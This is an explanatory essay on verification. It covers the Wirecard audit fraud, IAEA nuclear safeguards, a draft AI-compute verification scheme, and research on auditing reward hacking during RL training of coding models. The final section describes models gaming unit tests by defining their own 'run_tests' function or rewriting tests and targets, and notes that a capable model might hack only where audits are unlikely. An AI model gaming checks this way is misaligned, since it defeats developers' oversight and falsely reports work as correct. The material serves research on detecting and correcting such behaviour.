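People at Wirecard could influence nearly all of these documents, so they provided less redundancy than they appeared to. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran its Dubai subsidiary and later testified against his colleagues, said he had made false bank statements in the trustee's name and passed them to the trustee, who sent them on to EY. The head of accounting later admitted forging documents KPMG had requested but denied taking part in the wider fraud, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022).

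In the detection formula, *d* was close to zero, so EY could have checked every euro in the escrow accounts against the trustee's letters and still found nothing wrong.

Judges in Munich rejected the claim by Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, that he was a victim of the fraud, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reports that they plan to give their verdict on him and two others on 14 January 2027.

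### Separating the people who report from the people who confirm

Companies try to prevent such frauds through *segregation of duties*, which means dividing a task so that an employee would need an accomplice to both commit a fraud and hide it. For example, one employee approves payments, another records them, and a third compares the records with the bank's.

At Wirecard, the same small group could influence the reported balance, the letter that confirmed it and the answers to the auditor's questions. KPMG found that the companies involved had no documented check by a second person when they converted foreign currencies. Wirecard told KPMG that its management board kept no minutes of its meetings.

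The trustee was independent of Wirecard on paper, but a Singapore court found that its director had issued false letters to keep his business relationship with Wirecard's executives and one of their associates. Gujarat's pollution auditors had a similar reason to please the factories that paid them. In January 2026, the Singapore court sentenced the director to ten years in prison for 13 false letters covering more than €1.1 billion, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026). It sentenced the associate to six and a half years, and both men said they would appeal.

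American rules on confirmation have since become stricter. The PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, adopted a new standard, *AS 2310*, for fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. It did so partly because its inspectors kept finding auditors who had lost control of the confirmation process, according to the Federal Register (2023). The standard requires auditors to choose the items, send the requests and receive the replies themselves. They must either confirm cash with a knowledgeable outside source or look directly at that source's records. They may not use a service to carry the messages if the company being audited could override the service's controls.

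The standard also lists signs that someone has intercepted a reply, such as an unexpected return address or a missing signature. According to the standard, a blank form, on which the respondent fills in the balance, may produce better evidence than one that already contains the company's number. EY's 2016 request to the trustee was apparently closer to a blank form, and the first answer was true.

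These rules did not govern EY's audits of Wirecard, and they might not have been enough to stop the fraud. The trustee's 2016 letters came directly to EY, with the right address and letterhead. An auditor could still treat a trustee as the outside source, although the standard requires auditors to consider what they know about a respondent's objectivity. KPMG found no evidence that Wirecard had ever assessed the trustee's reliability. If a reply is unreliable, the standard suggests viewing the account on the bank's own secure website, which bypasses both the company and the trustee.

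## Nuclear safeguards and a similar proposal for AI computing

Wirecard's auditors relied on documents that people at the company could influence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a harder job because it checks governments, which can control a plant, its records and its staff. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and agree to let the agency verify, through checks called *safeguards*, that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to its summary of the year.

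### Accounts, seals, cameras and inspections

Safeguards start with *material accountancy*, which works like a stock count. The *Safeguards Glossary* of the IAEA (2022) treats the other measures at a plant as complements to it. For each period, the operator of the plant calculates

material unaccounted for = starting stock + additions − removals − final stock.

Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 5,000, ships 4,900 and measures 1,096 at the end. It should have 1,100, so 4 kilograms are unaccounted for. Every weighing and chemical analysis has some error, and if the combined errors have a standard deviation of 3 kilograms, they could easily produce a gap of 4. The agency typically treats a gap as significant only when it exceeds two or three standard deviations, here 6 or 9 kilograms.

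Accounts can't reveal a loss smaller than the measurement errors, and they depend on the operator's own figures. Inspectors therefore measure a random sample of items themselves and compare the results with the records.

An inspector's measurement describes an item only on the day of the visit, so inspectors use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. Nobody can open a sealed container without leaving evidence, and some electronic seals record every opening. If the seal, its wire and the container are all intact at the next visit, inspectors can rely on the old measurement. Cameras record what happens around the material while no inspector is there.

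These devices can show that something happened, but not that material is missing. For example, a worker may break a seal by accident or in an emergency. The agency settles such cases by measuring the material again, so the cheap sensors help it decide where to make the expensive measurements.

### Paired devices that must not fail together

The IAEA normally uses two devices for material that is difficult to measure again. The 2001 edition of its glossary distinguishes two ways of doing so. One is to add a similar device as a backup, which protects against a breakdown. The other, *dual containment and surveillance*, is stricter. The two devices must cover every plausible route by which someone could remove the material, they must work independently, and no single failure or method of tampering may defeat both. Two different types of seal would qualify, as would a seal and a camera.

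In the beta-factor model, pairing a camera with a seal lowers β, which would stay high if the second device were an identical camera. The agency's rule also covers deliberate causes, which engineers usually leave out when they estimate β from accident records.

The agency accepts the result only if both devices worked properly, both support the operator's declarations and neither shows signs of tampering. Inspectors treat one bad result as a reason to investigate, whereas the A320's flight computers rejected the sensor that disagreed with the other two. The inspectors' approach produces more false alarms, but they can tolerate these because they can stop and check, while an aircraft needs a reading to keep flying.

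### From a bomb's worth of material to a sample

To decide how many items to measure, inspectors start from a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of material at which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. For uranium, it is 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 if the uranium is highly enriched, and 75 kilograms of the isotope if it is not, as in the fuel of most power reactors.

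The inspectors then choose a detection probability, commonly 20%, 50% or 90%. Suppose a store holds *N* items and a significant quantity could be missing only if at least *D* of them were false. If inspectors measure *n* items at random, each false item escapes with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, and all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)ᴰ. Setting this equal to *q*, the accepted chance of missing the diversion, gives the agency's formula:

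*n* = *N*(1 − *q*^(1/*D*)).

If a store holds 200 fuel assemblies, each containing 20 kilograms of uranium-235, diverting 75 kilograms would require falsifying at least four of them (75/20 = 3.75). For a 50% chance of detection, inspectors must check 200 × (1 − 0.5^(1/4)) = 31.8 assemblies, rounded up to 32. A 20% chance requires checking 11 assemblies, and a 90% chance requires 88.

Unlike financial auditors, who look for a given share of false cases, nuclear inspectors look for a given amount, so they need more measurements in a larger store. If four such assemblies are false, a 50% chance of finding at least one takes 32 measurements in a store of 200 and 319 in a store of 2,000.

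The calculation assumes that inspectors will recognize a false item when they measure it. They therefore divide the sample among several methods. A quick radiation measurement is enough to show that most of an item's material is missing, but smaller shortfalls require slower, more precise laboratory analysis.

### Inspections on random dates

Scheduled inspections have the same weakness as air monitors that run on published dates, and they also miss items that arrive and leave between visits. In a *short-notice random inspection*, inspectors visit the plant on a random date with little or no warning.

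Every day, the operator enters the contents of new items into a secure computer called a mailbox, and agrees to keep those items on site for a certain time. When inspectors arrive, they open the mailbox and measure a random sample of the items declared to be there. The operator makes each declaration before knowing whether anyone will check it, so the sample represents all the declarations, including those for items that left before the inspectors came. Georgia's election officials published their counts before rolling the dice for the same reason.

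*Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* describes a six-month trial in 1993 at a Westinghouse fuel plant in the United States. The staff declared incoming uranium cylinders and finished fuel assemblies every day. Inspectors came eight times without warning, usually straight from the IAEA's regional office in Canada.

Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, worked out how the method could replace monthly visits to a plant that enriches uranium. The fewer the inspections, the longer the plant has to hold each cylinder. Six random inspections a year would be enough if the plant held cylinders for 32 days, and with 18 inspections it could release them after 11 days. As a compromise between the agency's travel and the operator's delays, they suggested 10 to 14 inspections a year,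 with holding times from 20 days down to 14.

Random dates can also reveal activity that a scheduled visit would miss. Inspectors were already going to such plants as often as 17 to 21 times a year, but had no way of detecting low-enriched uranium that a plant produced without declaring it. In the researchers' example, producing a significant quantity would take 19 days, during which undeclared cylinders would be attached to the equipment. The plant would avoid the two weeks of the annual stock count, which leaves 351 days. The chance that at least one of 13 random inspections falls within those 19 days is

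1 − (1 − 19/351)¹³ ≈ 0.51.

If the operator knew the dates in advance, 13 visits could miss all 19 days. Even short notice gives an operator some time, so Boyer and colleagues proposed using cameras to record the area from the announcement until the inspectors arrive.

The agency has made these inspections part of its approach to fuel fabrication plants. At these plants, the inspections can also replace simultaneous visits to several plants, which inspectors otherwise need so that they don't count the same material twice.

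### The buildings Iraq did not declare

All these methods check material and places that a government has declared. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and inspectors visited two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage facility at its Tuwaitha research center twice a year. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), these occupied not much more than a quarter of the site, and the agency had no hard information about the rest.

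After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to declare its full nuclear program. In April, Iraq submitted a list that left out its uranium processing and enrichment plants and its weapons development sites, according to an IAEA text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections that followed, wrote that Iraq had gone far toward carrying out its weapons ambitions.

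Measuring every declared item at Tuwaitha would not have revealed the hidden plants. The accounts, seals and inspections all relied on Iraq's list of facilities, so they failed together when that list was incomplete. An election audit fails in the same way when a box of ballots is missing from the manifest.

In 1993 the agency began Programme 93+2, a reform that aimed to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. It led to the 1997 Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places in countries that accept it. NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, links the protocol to Iraq and to a hidden plant in North Korea, and PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* adds events in South Africa.

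Inspectors also began to wipe surfaces with very clean cloth to collect traces of nuclear work. Laboratories analyze single particles about a thousandth of a millimeter across, which can reveal past activity in a building. In 2019 and 2020 the IAEA visited three places that Iran had not declared and found man-made uranium particles at each, according to a statement by its director general.

Traces are useful only if inspectors can get in to collect them. IAEA (2025) reported in November that inspectors had returned to many of the Iranian facilities that were unaffected by the military attacks in June. They had not regained full access, and the agency urgently needed to establish the status of Iran's enriched uranium.

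### A proposal for AI data centers

If governments agreed to limit how they develop or use AI, each would want to verify what the others' data centers were doing. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a way to do this. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The proposal is a working draft, published to invite corrections, and nobody has built the whole system.

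The operator of a data center has customers' data and trade secrets to protect, so the verifier can't simply copy the traffic. The system instead relies on *hashes*, short codes calculated from data. Changing the data changes the hash, but nobody can work backward from the hash to the data. It works in five steps:

1. Devices called network taps copy the traffic that enters and leaves groups of AI machines. They calculate hashes of it and send only the hashes to the verifier.
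2. The operator stores the traffic itself, or keeps the means to reproduce it.
3. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to supply the matching data to a sealed set of computers inside the data center.
4. At least three computers, with different hardware, software and suppliers, check the data against the hashes and run the AI model again to see whether it gives the recorded output. The operator trusts one of the computers, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the third.
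5. Software on each computer checks whether the work broke the agreed rules. The result leaves the sealed area only if all the computers agree, and it contains as little information as possible.

Like the mailbox at a nuclear plant, the hashes commit the operator to a record before anyone chooses what to check. A missing record, or one that doesn't match its hash, counts as a failed check.

Cankaya uses several computers because rival governments can't easily build one they both trust. According to the draft, nuclear arms control researchers tried to build one for three decades and failed with anything more complex than extremely simple chips. In Cankaya's system, each side has to trust only its own computer and a few simple parts that both can inspect, such as glass fibers that split a beam of light. The computers must not share weaknesses, which is also the IAEA's rule for paired devices.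 But separately built computers could still share a mistake, as Knight and Leveson's student programs did, and agree on a wrong result.

### What each layer depends on

Every layer of the system works only if certain things are true of the others.

| Layer | What it contributes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, cameras and physical inspections | Keep people from altering the equipment or the cables | The verifier knows about every relevant data center |
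| Network taps | Commit the operator to a record of the traffic | Physical security ensures that no traffic bypasses them |
| Random checks | Put every record at risk of inspection | The taps' hashes are complete, and the operator can supply the data |
| Recomputation | Shows whether the recorded work gives the recorded output | The records are detailed enough to repeat the work exactly |
| Screening software | Identifies work that breaks the rules | Recomputation has confirmed that the records are true |

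A data center that the verifier doesn't know about has no taps, and the draft does not cover how to find such a data center. The agency's experience in Iraq suggests that a treaty would need a separate way to detect undeclared computing, such as tracking AI chips.

Exact recomputation is also difficult. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. To repeat a calculation exactly, the verifier has to use the same order, which depends on the hardware, the software versions and how many requests the machine processed together. Cankaya has reproduced the rounding for Qwen3 4B, a small language model, and argues that operators could record the necessary details with little overhead. Training is harder to monitor than ordinary use because the machines exchange far more data.

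The sealed computers create a risk for the operator too, because they handle its secrets and the verifier controls one of them. Cankaya considers even a few leaked bits potentially serious. A faulty result can leak one bit, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

A *zero-knowledge proof* might eventually make the sealed computers unnecessary. It is a cryptographic proof that a calculation gave a certain result, and it reveals nothing else about the data. These proofs are still slow, and with one existing method, a single proof for a model with 13 billion parameters takes about 13 minutes on one AI chip.

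Random sampling makes even such slow checks useful. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. If 100 of the chips only produced proofs, they could check about 11,000 requests a day, or one in 1.6 million. If no check failed that day, the detection formula would give 95% confidence that at most 0.028% of the requests broke the rules.

Because 0.028% of 17 billion requests is almost five million, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The IAEA avoids this problem by first setting an amount of material that matters, then calculating the sample from that amount. AI verification has no equivalent of a significant quantity yet, and Cankaya asks readers how much hidden computing would be enough to matter.

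### When catching one violation is enough

Cankaya assumes that a cheating government wants to remain undetected. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell called such a party a *covert adversary*. A covert adversary fails as soon as anyone notices a single attempt, so the verifier can leave most of the work unchecked, as long as the deterrence condition holds. If the attacker didn't mind being noticed, it could keep trying every method, and the defender would have to block them all.

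Random checks work best against violations that take a lot of computing. If one in every 1.6 million requests is checked, a government that made ten million forbidden requests would have a 99.8% chance of having at least one checked. With 100,000 requests, the chance would be about 6%, and with a single request it would be practically zero.

One detection is also decisive only if an alarm reliably means cheating. A mismatch could come from a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or from a mistake in the verifier's software. Even if only 0.1% of honest requests failed the check, 11,000 checks a day would produce 11 false alarms. The verifier would deter cheating less if it got used to dismissing them, and the agreement would soon collapse if it treated each one as a breach. Cankaya calls for a procedure that always attributes an alarm to either error or malice, but leaves its details open.

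Nuclear inspectors can often resolve an alarm by measuring the material again. Repeating a computation can likewise show whether a record is accurate, but not whether an answer about, for example, chemistry was part of a forbidden use. The draft suggests leaving such questions to AI inspectors, whose mistakes would add to the false alarms.

Deterrence also depends on the cheater still having something to lose when the violation is discovered. A government that expects one secret project to give it a decisive advantage may not care if others find out afterward. Exposure might not deter a misaligned AI model either, but the proposal covers only human adversaries.

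If a party needs to cheat only once, a check has to come early enough for others to intervene. The IAEA sets deadlines for this reason. According to Boyer and colleagues, it aimed to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium within a year, and of highly enriched uranium within a month, because a government could turn the latter into a weapon much sooner. Cankaya's system would let a verifier recheck old records years later with better software. That increases the risk for a government that fears exposure, but it can't stop a project that has already succeeded.

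## Spending a limited number of audits while training coding models

In Java, the threat of an audit reduced theft even in villages that auditors had not yet visited. A model in training responds only to audits that take place, so a developer who can audit only some of its answers has to choose carefully which ones to check and what reward to give those that fail.

The developer's weak verifier is usually a set of unit tests. A *hack* is a wrong answer that the weak verifier accepts.

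### What the training record leaves out

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proved that, without audits, no method can be sure of finding the hacks from the record of a training run. That record contains every task, every answer, the weak verifier's verdict on each answer and every change to the model's parameters. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual name for training on automated checks.

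The proof compares two possible worlds in which the verifier gives the same verdicts but the correct answer differs. Suppose the verifier accepts two answers to a task, A and B. In one world A is correct and B is a hack, and in the other the reverse is true. Training uses only the verdicts, so two runs that start from the same model and make the same random choices produce the same answer, verdict and update at the first step, and therefore at every later step. The training records are identical, so anyone who labels A from them has to give it the same label in both worlds, and that label is wrong in one of them.

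The record would be the same if every accepted answer were correct. An alarm based on it therefore goes off equally often whether or not there are hacks. The record also can't guarantee a safe remedy, because an update that makes B rarer removes hacks if there are any, but removes correct answers if there are none. Afrin and Shihab used a similar swap to prove that judges' scores can't reveal an error all the judges share.

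The result is about what can be guaranteed when answers are treated as symbols without meaning. An engineer who sees a program replace the test function can rule out one of the two worlds. But that knowledge comes from outside the verifier, and more verdicts from the same verifier don't supply it.

Hacks can also displace correct answers while the reward rises. In Moya and colleagues' simplest example, a model chooses among one correct answer, one hack and one answer that the verifier rejects. If *G* and *H* are the probabilities of the correct answer and the hack, ln(*H*/*G*) changes at the rate

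(1 − *G* − *H*)(*H* − *G*),

so whichever accepted answer is already more common pulls further ahead. Real models are more complicated because one parameter affects many answers. In a larger simulation, the verifier accepted two-thirds of the answers at the start. When a tenth of those were hacks, training increased the number of correct answers. When 30% were hacks, correct answers became more common at first and then rarer, and when half were hacks, they became rarer from the beginning.

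### Correcting the updates with audits

Moya and colleagues' remedy, called *projected audit correction*, uses audits to change each training update:

1. The developer audits each accepted answer with a known probability, such as 25%.
2. From the hacks that turn up, the developer estimates *h*, the direction in which changing the parameters would increase hacking fastest. At 25%, each hack counts four times, to stand in for the ones the audits missed.
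3. The developer estimates *g*, the direction that would increase acceptance fastest, and removes the part of *h* that points along *g*. This leaves *v* = *h* − ((*g* · *h*)/(*g* · *g*)) *g*.
4. The developer subtracts a multiple of *v* from the usual update.

Because *v* is perpendicular to *g*, subtracting *v* hardly changes the acceptance rate when updates are small. Accepted answers are either correct or hacks, so a correction that makes hacks rarer makes correct answers more common by the same amount. The correction still has to be strong enough to outweigh the ordinary reward's pull toward hacks.

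The researchers tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table, and the weak verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so the model could hack the verifier by copying the hint. Ordinary training raised acceptance from 69.5% to 99.4% and cut correctness from 30.5% to 2.2%. With the correction, the model answered 97.2% of test prompts correctly when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter, or about 72 answers per run. The figures after training are averages over five runs.

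Skipping the projection in step 3 worked about as well in the end (98.4% with full audits and 96.1% with a quarter of them). The projection only made the model improve sooner, so the information from the audits seems to have mattered more than how the researchers used it.

The method did much worse in a harder test. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried it on a model about six times as large that was learning arithmetic puzzles. Hacks rose to 65% of the model's answers, but ended at 15% without the projection. These were single runs of an adapted version that lacked the original's guarantees. The researchers used this version because the original had ruined the model within one step.

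### Two environments with a loophole

Li and colleagues mainly asked how to spend a fixed audit budget. They used two environments that other researchers had built. Each has a weak verifier with a loophole and a strong verifier that can determine whether an answer is right.

The LeetCode environment comes from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). The model writes programs for competition-style problems, and the grader calls a function named "run_tests". If the model's program defines its own function with that name, the grader runs the model's version instead. The strong verifier runs the problem's real tests.

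The other environment comes from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it submits one file with its solution and another with the test. It can cheat by changing the target to whatever its expression gives, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. The strong verifier checks the expression against the original numbers and target.

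| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Answers per training step | 16 to each of 16 problems | 8 to each of 32 puzzles |
| Hacks at the start | 24% of answers | 25% of answers |
| Audit budget | 33% of passing answers | 28% of passing answers |
| Reward for passing | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Reward for a well-formed failure | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Every run lasted 40 steps and began from a model that had already learned to hack. Li and colleagues repeated their main comparisons with three random seeds and committed to each comparison's design before running it.

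Developers can sometimes use their audits before reinforcement learning begins. Khalifa and colleagues first trained models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% were hacks. After reinforcement learning, one model that had hardly ever hacked before did so on more than 96% of puzzles. When the researchers removed the hacks from the examples first, the same model hardly hacked at all and solved about 78% of the puzzles, its best result under any remedy they tested. This filtering took one round of checks on a fixed set of examples, but it can't help with loopholes that a model discovers by itself, as two of the eight models did without seeing any examples.

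### How much a hack gains from its group

Both environments use *group-relative* training, in which the model writes several answers to one prompt and the algorithm scores them against each other. An answer's *advantage* is

*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*,

where *r* is its reward, *m* the average reward in its group and *s* the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

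Suppose four of 16 LeetCode answers pass, all of them hacks, and the other 12 earn 0.5. The average reward is 1.25 and the standard deviation about 1.34, so each hack has an advantage of (3.5 − 1.25)/1.34, or 1.68. If 12 of the 16 answers are hacks that pass, the average rises to 2.75, the standard deviation stays the same, and each hack's advantage is only 0.56. In general, when *k* of *K* answers pass and the others all earn the same lower reward, the advantage of a passing answer is

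√((*K* − 1)(*K* − *k*) / (*Kk*)).

For a group of 16, this is 3.75 when one answer passes and falls to zero when all of them do.

The hacks' advantages add up to about 6.7 in both examples, but the developer needs four audits to check every passing answer in one group and 12 in the other. Each audit therefore removes three times as much of the push toward hacking in the group with four passes.

### Why a caught hack needs a penalty

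Suppose the developer catches all four hacks in the smaller example and gives each a reward of 0.5, the same as an honest failure. All 16 answers now have the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the group doesn't change the model. The audits prevent this group from reinforcing hacking, but they don't train the model against it. Hacks in unaudited groups still have positive advantages, so hacking can keep becoming more common.

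Li and colleagues instead give a caught hack the reward 2*b* − *a*, where *a* is the reward for passing and *b* the reward for a well-formed failure. This *reflected penalty* is as far below *b* as *a* is above it. In the LeetCode environment, it is 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5. The group's average reward then drops to −0.25, each hack's advantage becomes −1.68, and each failure's becomes +0.56. Both advantages are the same size as before the audit, with their signs reversed.

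Taking away the reward is enough to discourage hacks if the group also contains correct answers. With four caught hacks at 0.5, four correct answers at 3.5 and eight failures at 0.5, each hack's advantage is −0.56. So forfeiture works worst on problems that the model can't solve honestly, and the same is true for an agent that weighs losses against gains.

Mild penalties may have worked for Khalifa and colleagues because the model was able to solve puzzles. They subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from a hack's reward of 1, so even with the largest penalty, a hack earned more than a failed test, which earned zero. All three penalties still brought hacking below 20%, and the larger ones worked better. A developer needs only a program that compares files to apply them, because every hack in this environment involves editing a file. Telling the model not to edit the tests also reduced hacking, but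 the share of puzzles it solved fell to zero under the stricter version of that instruction.

In Li and colleagues' LeetCode runs, whether the audits worked depended on the penalty for caught hacks. At each step, they audited the eight groups with the fewest passing answers. When caught hacks earned a reward of 0.5, hacks made up 46% of answers in the last ten steps, about as many as when they audited eight random groups (42%). With a reward of −2.5, hacks made up 0.04%. They ran each version once.

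Even auditing every passing answer did not reliably eliminate hacks without a penalty. Three runs with a reward of 0.5 ended with hack rates of 21%, 1% and 8%, while three runs with a reward of −2.5 ended with no hacks.

### Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first

Li and colleagues' method audits whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passing answers, until the budget runs out. Suppose five groups have 2, 4, 6, 12 and 12 passing answers, and the budget is 12 audits, a third of the total. The method checks every passing answer in the first three groups. An auditor who took the groups in random order might spend all 12 audits on one group.

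If the next group has more passes than there are audits left, the method audits the whole group with a probability that makes the expected number of audits equal the number left. For example, with three audits left and a group of 12 passes, the probability is 3/12.

The researchers proved that this order leaves the least total advantage on hacks among methods that audit whole groups, depend only on the number of passes and use a fixed penalty. The proof assumes that an audit is worth no more in a group with many passes than in one with few. This assumption held exactly or very nearly in the data they checked.

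On LeetCode, with the same penalty and the same budget rule, the order of the audits decided the outcome.

| Which passing answers the developer audits | Hacks in the last ten steps | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 0 |
| Single answers at random | 46–56% | about 2,650 |
| Whole groups at random | 36–52% | 2,451–2,714 |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |

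Auditing the groups with the fewest passing answers first brought hacking close to zero within about ten steps for all three seeds. It also took about half as many audits as the random orders, because the budget was a share of the passing answers and fewer answers passed as hacks disappeared. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of its audits caught a hack, compared with 44% to 46% when the groups were in random order.

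In Countdown-Code, one run that audited random groups ended with 50% hacks, compared with 0.1% when the researchers audited the groups with the fewest passes first. The random run's model also had a solve rate 5.3 percentage points lower on new puzzles. On LeetCode, the two methods showed no clear difference in correct answers, which suggests that the hacks mostly replaced honest failures.

A developer who tested the LeetCode models only on easy problems could have missed the hacking. After training with random group audits, the models defined their own test function in nearly every answer. On the easiest third of new problems, they usually also solved the problem, so only 2% of their answers were hacks, compared with 32% on the hardest third.

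The number of passes is a guide to where to look, much as the Gujarat regulator's knowledge of its factories was, and the developer gets it without extra work. It is far from perfect, since a hypothetical rule based on advance knowledge of which answers were hacks achieved the same result in Countdown-Code with 648 audits instead of 1,403.

### Smaller budgets and larger penalties

When the researchers could audit only 10% of passing answers, the method failed on LeetCode. Two runs ended with 40% and 45% hacks because the researchers audited too few groups to outweigh the reinforcement of hacks elsewhere. When they could audit 20%, two runs ended with 0.1% and 0.3% hacks.

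The 20% runs used roughly 840 audits each, only slightly more than the 801 in one of the failed 10% runs, where widespread hacking kept the number of passing answers high. A developer who audits too little at first may therefore use almost as many audits without stopping the hacking.

Li and colleagues tried to make the 10% audit budget work with a penalty of −11.5. Hacking fell to 2% by the middle of the run but was back at 10% in the last five steps. When they continued the run, hacking reached 45% within ten more steps.

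The larger penalty had so little effect because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which grows with the penalty. In a group of 16, no answer can have an advantage below −3.75, however low its reward. If all the passing answers are hacks and the developer catches them all, any penalty below *b* gives essentially the same advantages. At the usual budget, a run with a penalty of −0.25 therefore worked about as well as runs with −2.5.

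Enlarging the correction after this division avoids the limit. In a single run, the researchers multiplied the change in the advantages of audited groups by 3.1. A 10% budget was then enough, and the run ended with 0.04% hacks, using 456 audits for 10,240 answers.

Li and colleagues could predict most of these outcomes before training. They applied each audit method to the starting model's answers to about 1,000 prompts and added up the advantages of the hacks. If the total was negative, they predicted that hacking would disappear. This prediction was right for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded it in advance. They did not compare it with a simpler method.

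The sign of the total was more informative than its size. In a test that started later in training, the simpler method ended with 31% hacks, while a more flexible method that made the total more negative ended with 48%.

### Random audits with larger corrections

Random audits failed at these budgets partly because hacking still earned more reward on average than failing honestly. On a LeetCode problem that the model can't solve, a hack raises the reward by 3 (from 0.5 to 3.5), and being caught lowers it by 6 (from 3.5 to −2.5). By the deterrence condition, the developer would have to audit more than half of the passing answers to make hacking worse than failing honestly, but the budget covered only a third. The average reward for a hack was therefore about 3.5 − 6/3 = 1.5, three times the reward for an honest failure.

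Random audits did stop most hacking when Li and colleagues enlarged the correction to make up for the answers they didn't check. If *p* is the audit probability and *c* the reward a hack would get under full auditing, a caught hack receives

*a* + (*c* − *a*)/*p*.

In Countdown-Code, with *p* at 28% and *c* at −0.8, this is 1.2 − 2/0.28, or about −5.94. A hack's average reward is then 0.28 × (−5.94) + 0.72 × 1.2 = −0.8, the same as if the researchers had audited everything. With this change, fewer than 1% of answers were hacks at the end of all three runs, which used about as many audits as the targeted method.

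But the resulting models' solve rate on new puzzles was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than that of models trained with targeted audits. Some of their answers hit the length limit, but letting the models finish those answers barely changed the gap.

Li and colleagues also tested a method from Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman that audits whole groups at random and scales up the resulting change in advantages. A hack might have an advantage of 1.68 without an audit and −1.68 with one. If the developer audits a third of the groups, the method triples the change of −3.35, so the hack's advantage is about −8.4 when its group is audited and 1.68 when it isn't. The average is again −1.68.

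In Countdown-Code, this reduced hacking to between 0.4% and 2.2%, but the models scored 8 to 11.5 points lower on new puzzles than models trained with targeted audits. On LeetCode, the final hacking rates were 0.1%, 3.4% and 0.2%, with no clear loss of accuracy. The LeetCode accuracy result is weak evidence, because accuracy there barely changed even when hacking was widespread.

The loss in Countdown-Code seems to come from the randomness of the corrections. A full audit has the same average effect on an update as Sakib and colleagues' method, and models trained with full audits scored within about two points of models trained with targeted audits. When the researchers gave groups with few passes a higher audit probability and scaled the corrections to match, they recovered 6.8 points in one run. They chose those probabilities using 5,250 checked answers that didn't count toward the audit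 budget.

### Training and deterrence

Under the deterrence condition, a larger sanction can make up for rarer audits. A similar rule holds for group-relative training if the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues proved that, in this case, audits affect the average update only through the product of the audit probability *p* and the change in a caught hack's reward. Scaling that change in proportion to 1/*p* keeps the product constant.

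When the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, the audit rate times the loss from being caught can exceed the gain from hacking and still not deter it. On LeetCode, the researchers audited 40% of groups at random with a penalty of −11.5. Being caught lowered the reward by 15, so the expected loss was 6, twice what a hack could gain, but hacking persisted in both runs. In a group where all the passes are hacks, an audit reverses the sign of each hack's advantage without changing its size, so the developer has to audit more than half of such groups whatever the penalty.

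The division also weakens large penalties on single answers. Suppose a Countdown-Code group contains four hacks and four failures, and the developer catches one hack and gives it a reward of −5.94. The caught hack's advantage is −2.42, but the other three hacks each have an advantage of +0.59 because the penalty lowers the group's average, so they become more likely. A run with this combination ended with 19% hacks.

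Rare, large corrections have another drawback that the deterrence condition omits. While a calculating agent can respond to the average loss without ever being caught, a training algorithm has to estimate that loss from the few answers the developer happened to audit. Each estimate changes parameters that the model also uses for honest work.

Training has an advantage over deterrence because penalizing hacks on some problems can also reduce hacking on problems that are rarely audited. The targeted method rarely audits easy problems, where most answers pass, so an agent that knew the developer's rule could keep hacking on them. In Li and colleagues' models, however, penalizing hacks on hard problems almost eliminated them on easy ones too, presumably because the model uses the same parameters for both. A more capable model that could tell which answers a developer was likely to audit might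 learn to hack only in the others.

### If the strong verifier makes mistakes

Li and colleagues assumed that the strong verifier is reliable and that training doesn't change how often it errs. These assumptions were reasonable in their environments, where the strong verifier was exact and practical enough to label every answer for measurement. Audits that need an engineer's time would be scarcer and less certain. Two of Wong and colleagues' other environments have no such exact check. In one, a model learns to flatter users who ask for medical advice, and in the other, it writes biographies.

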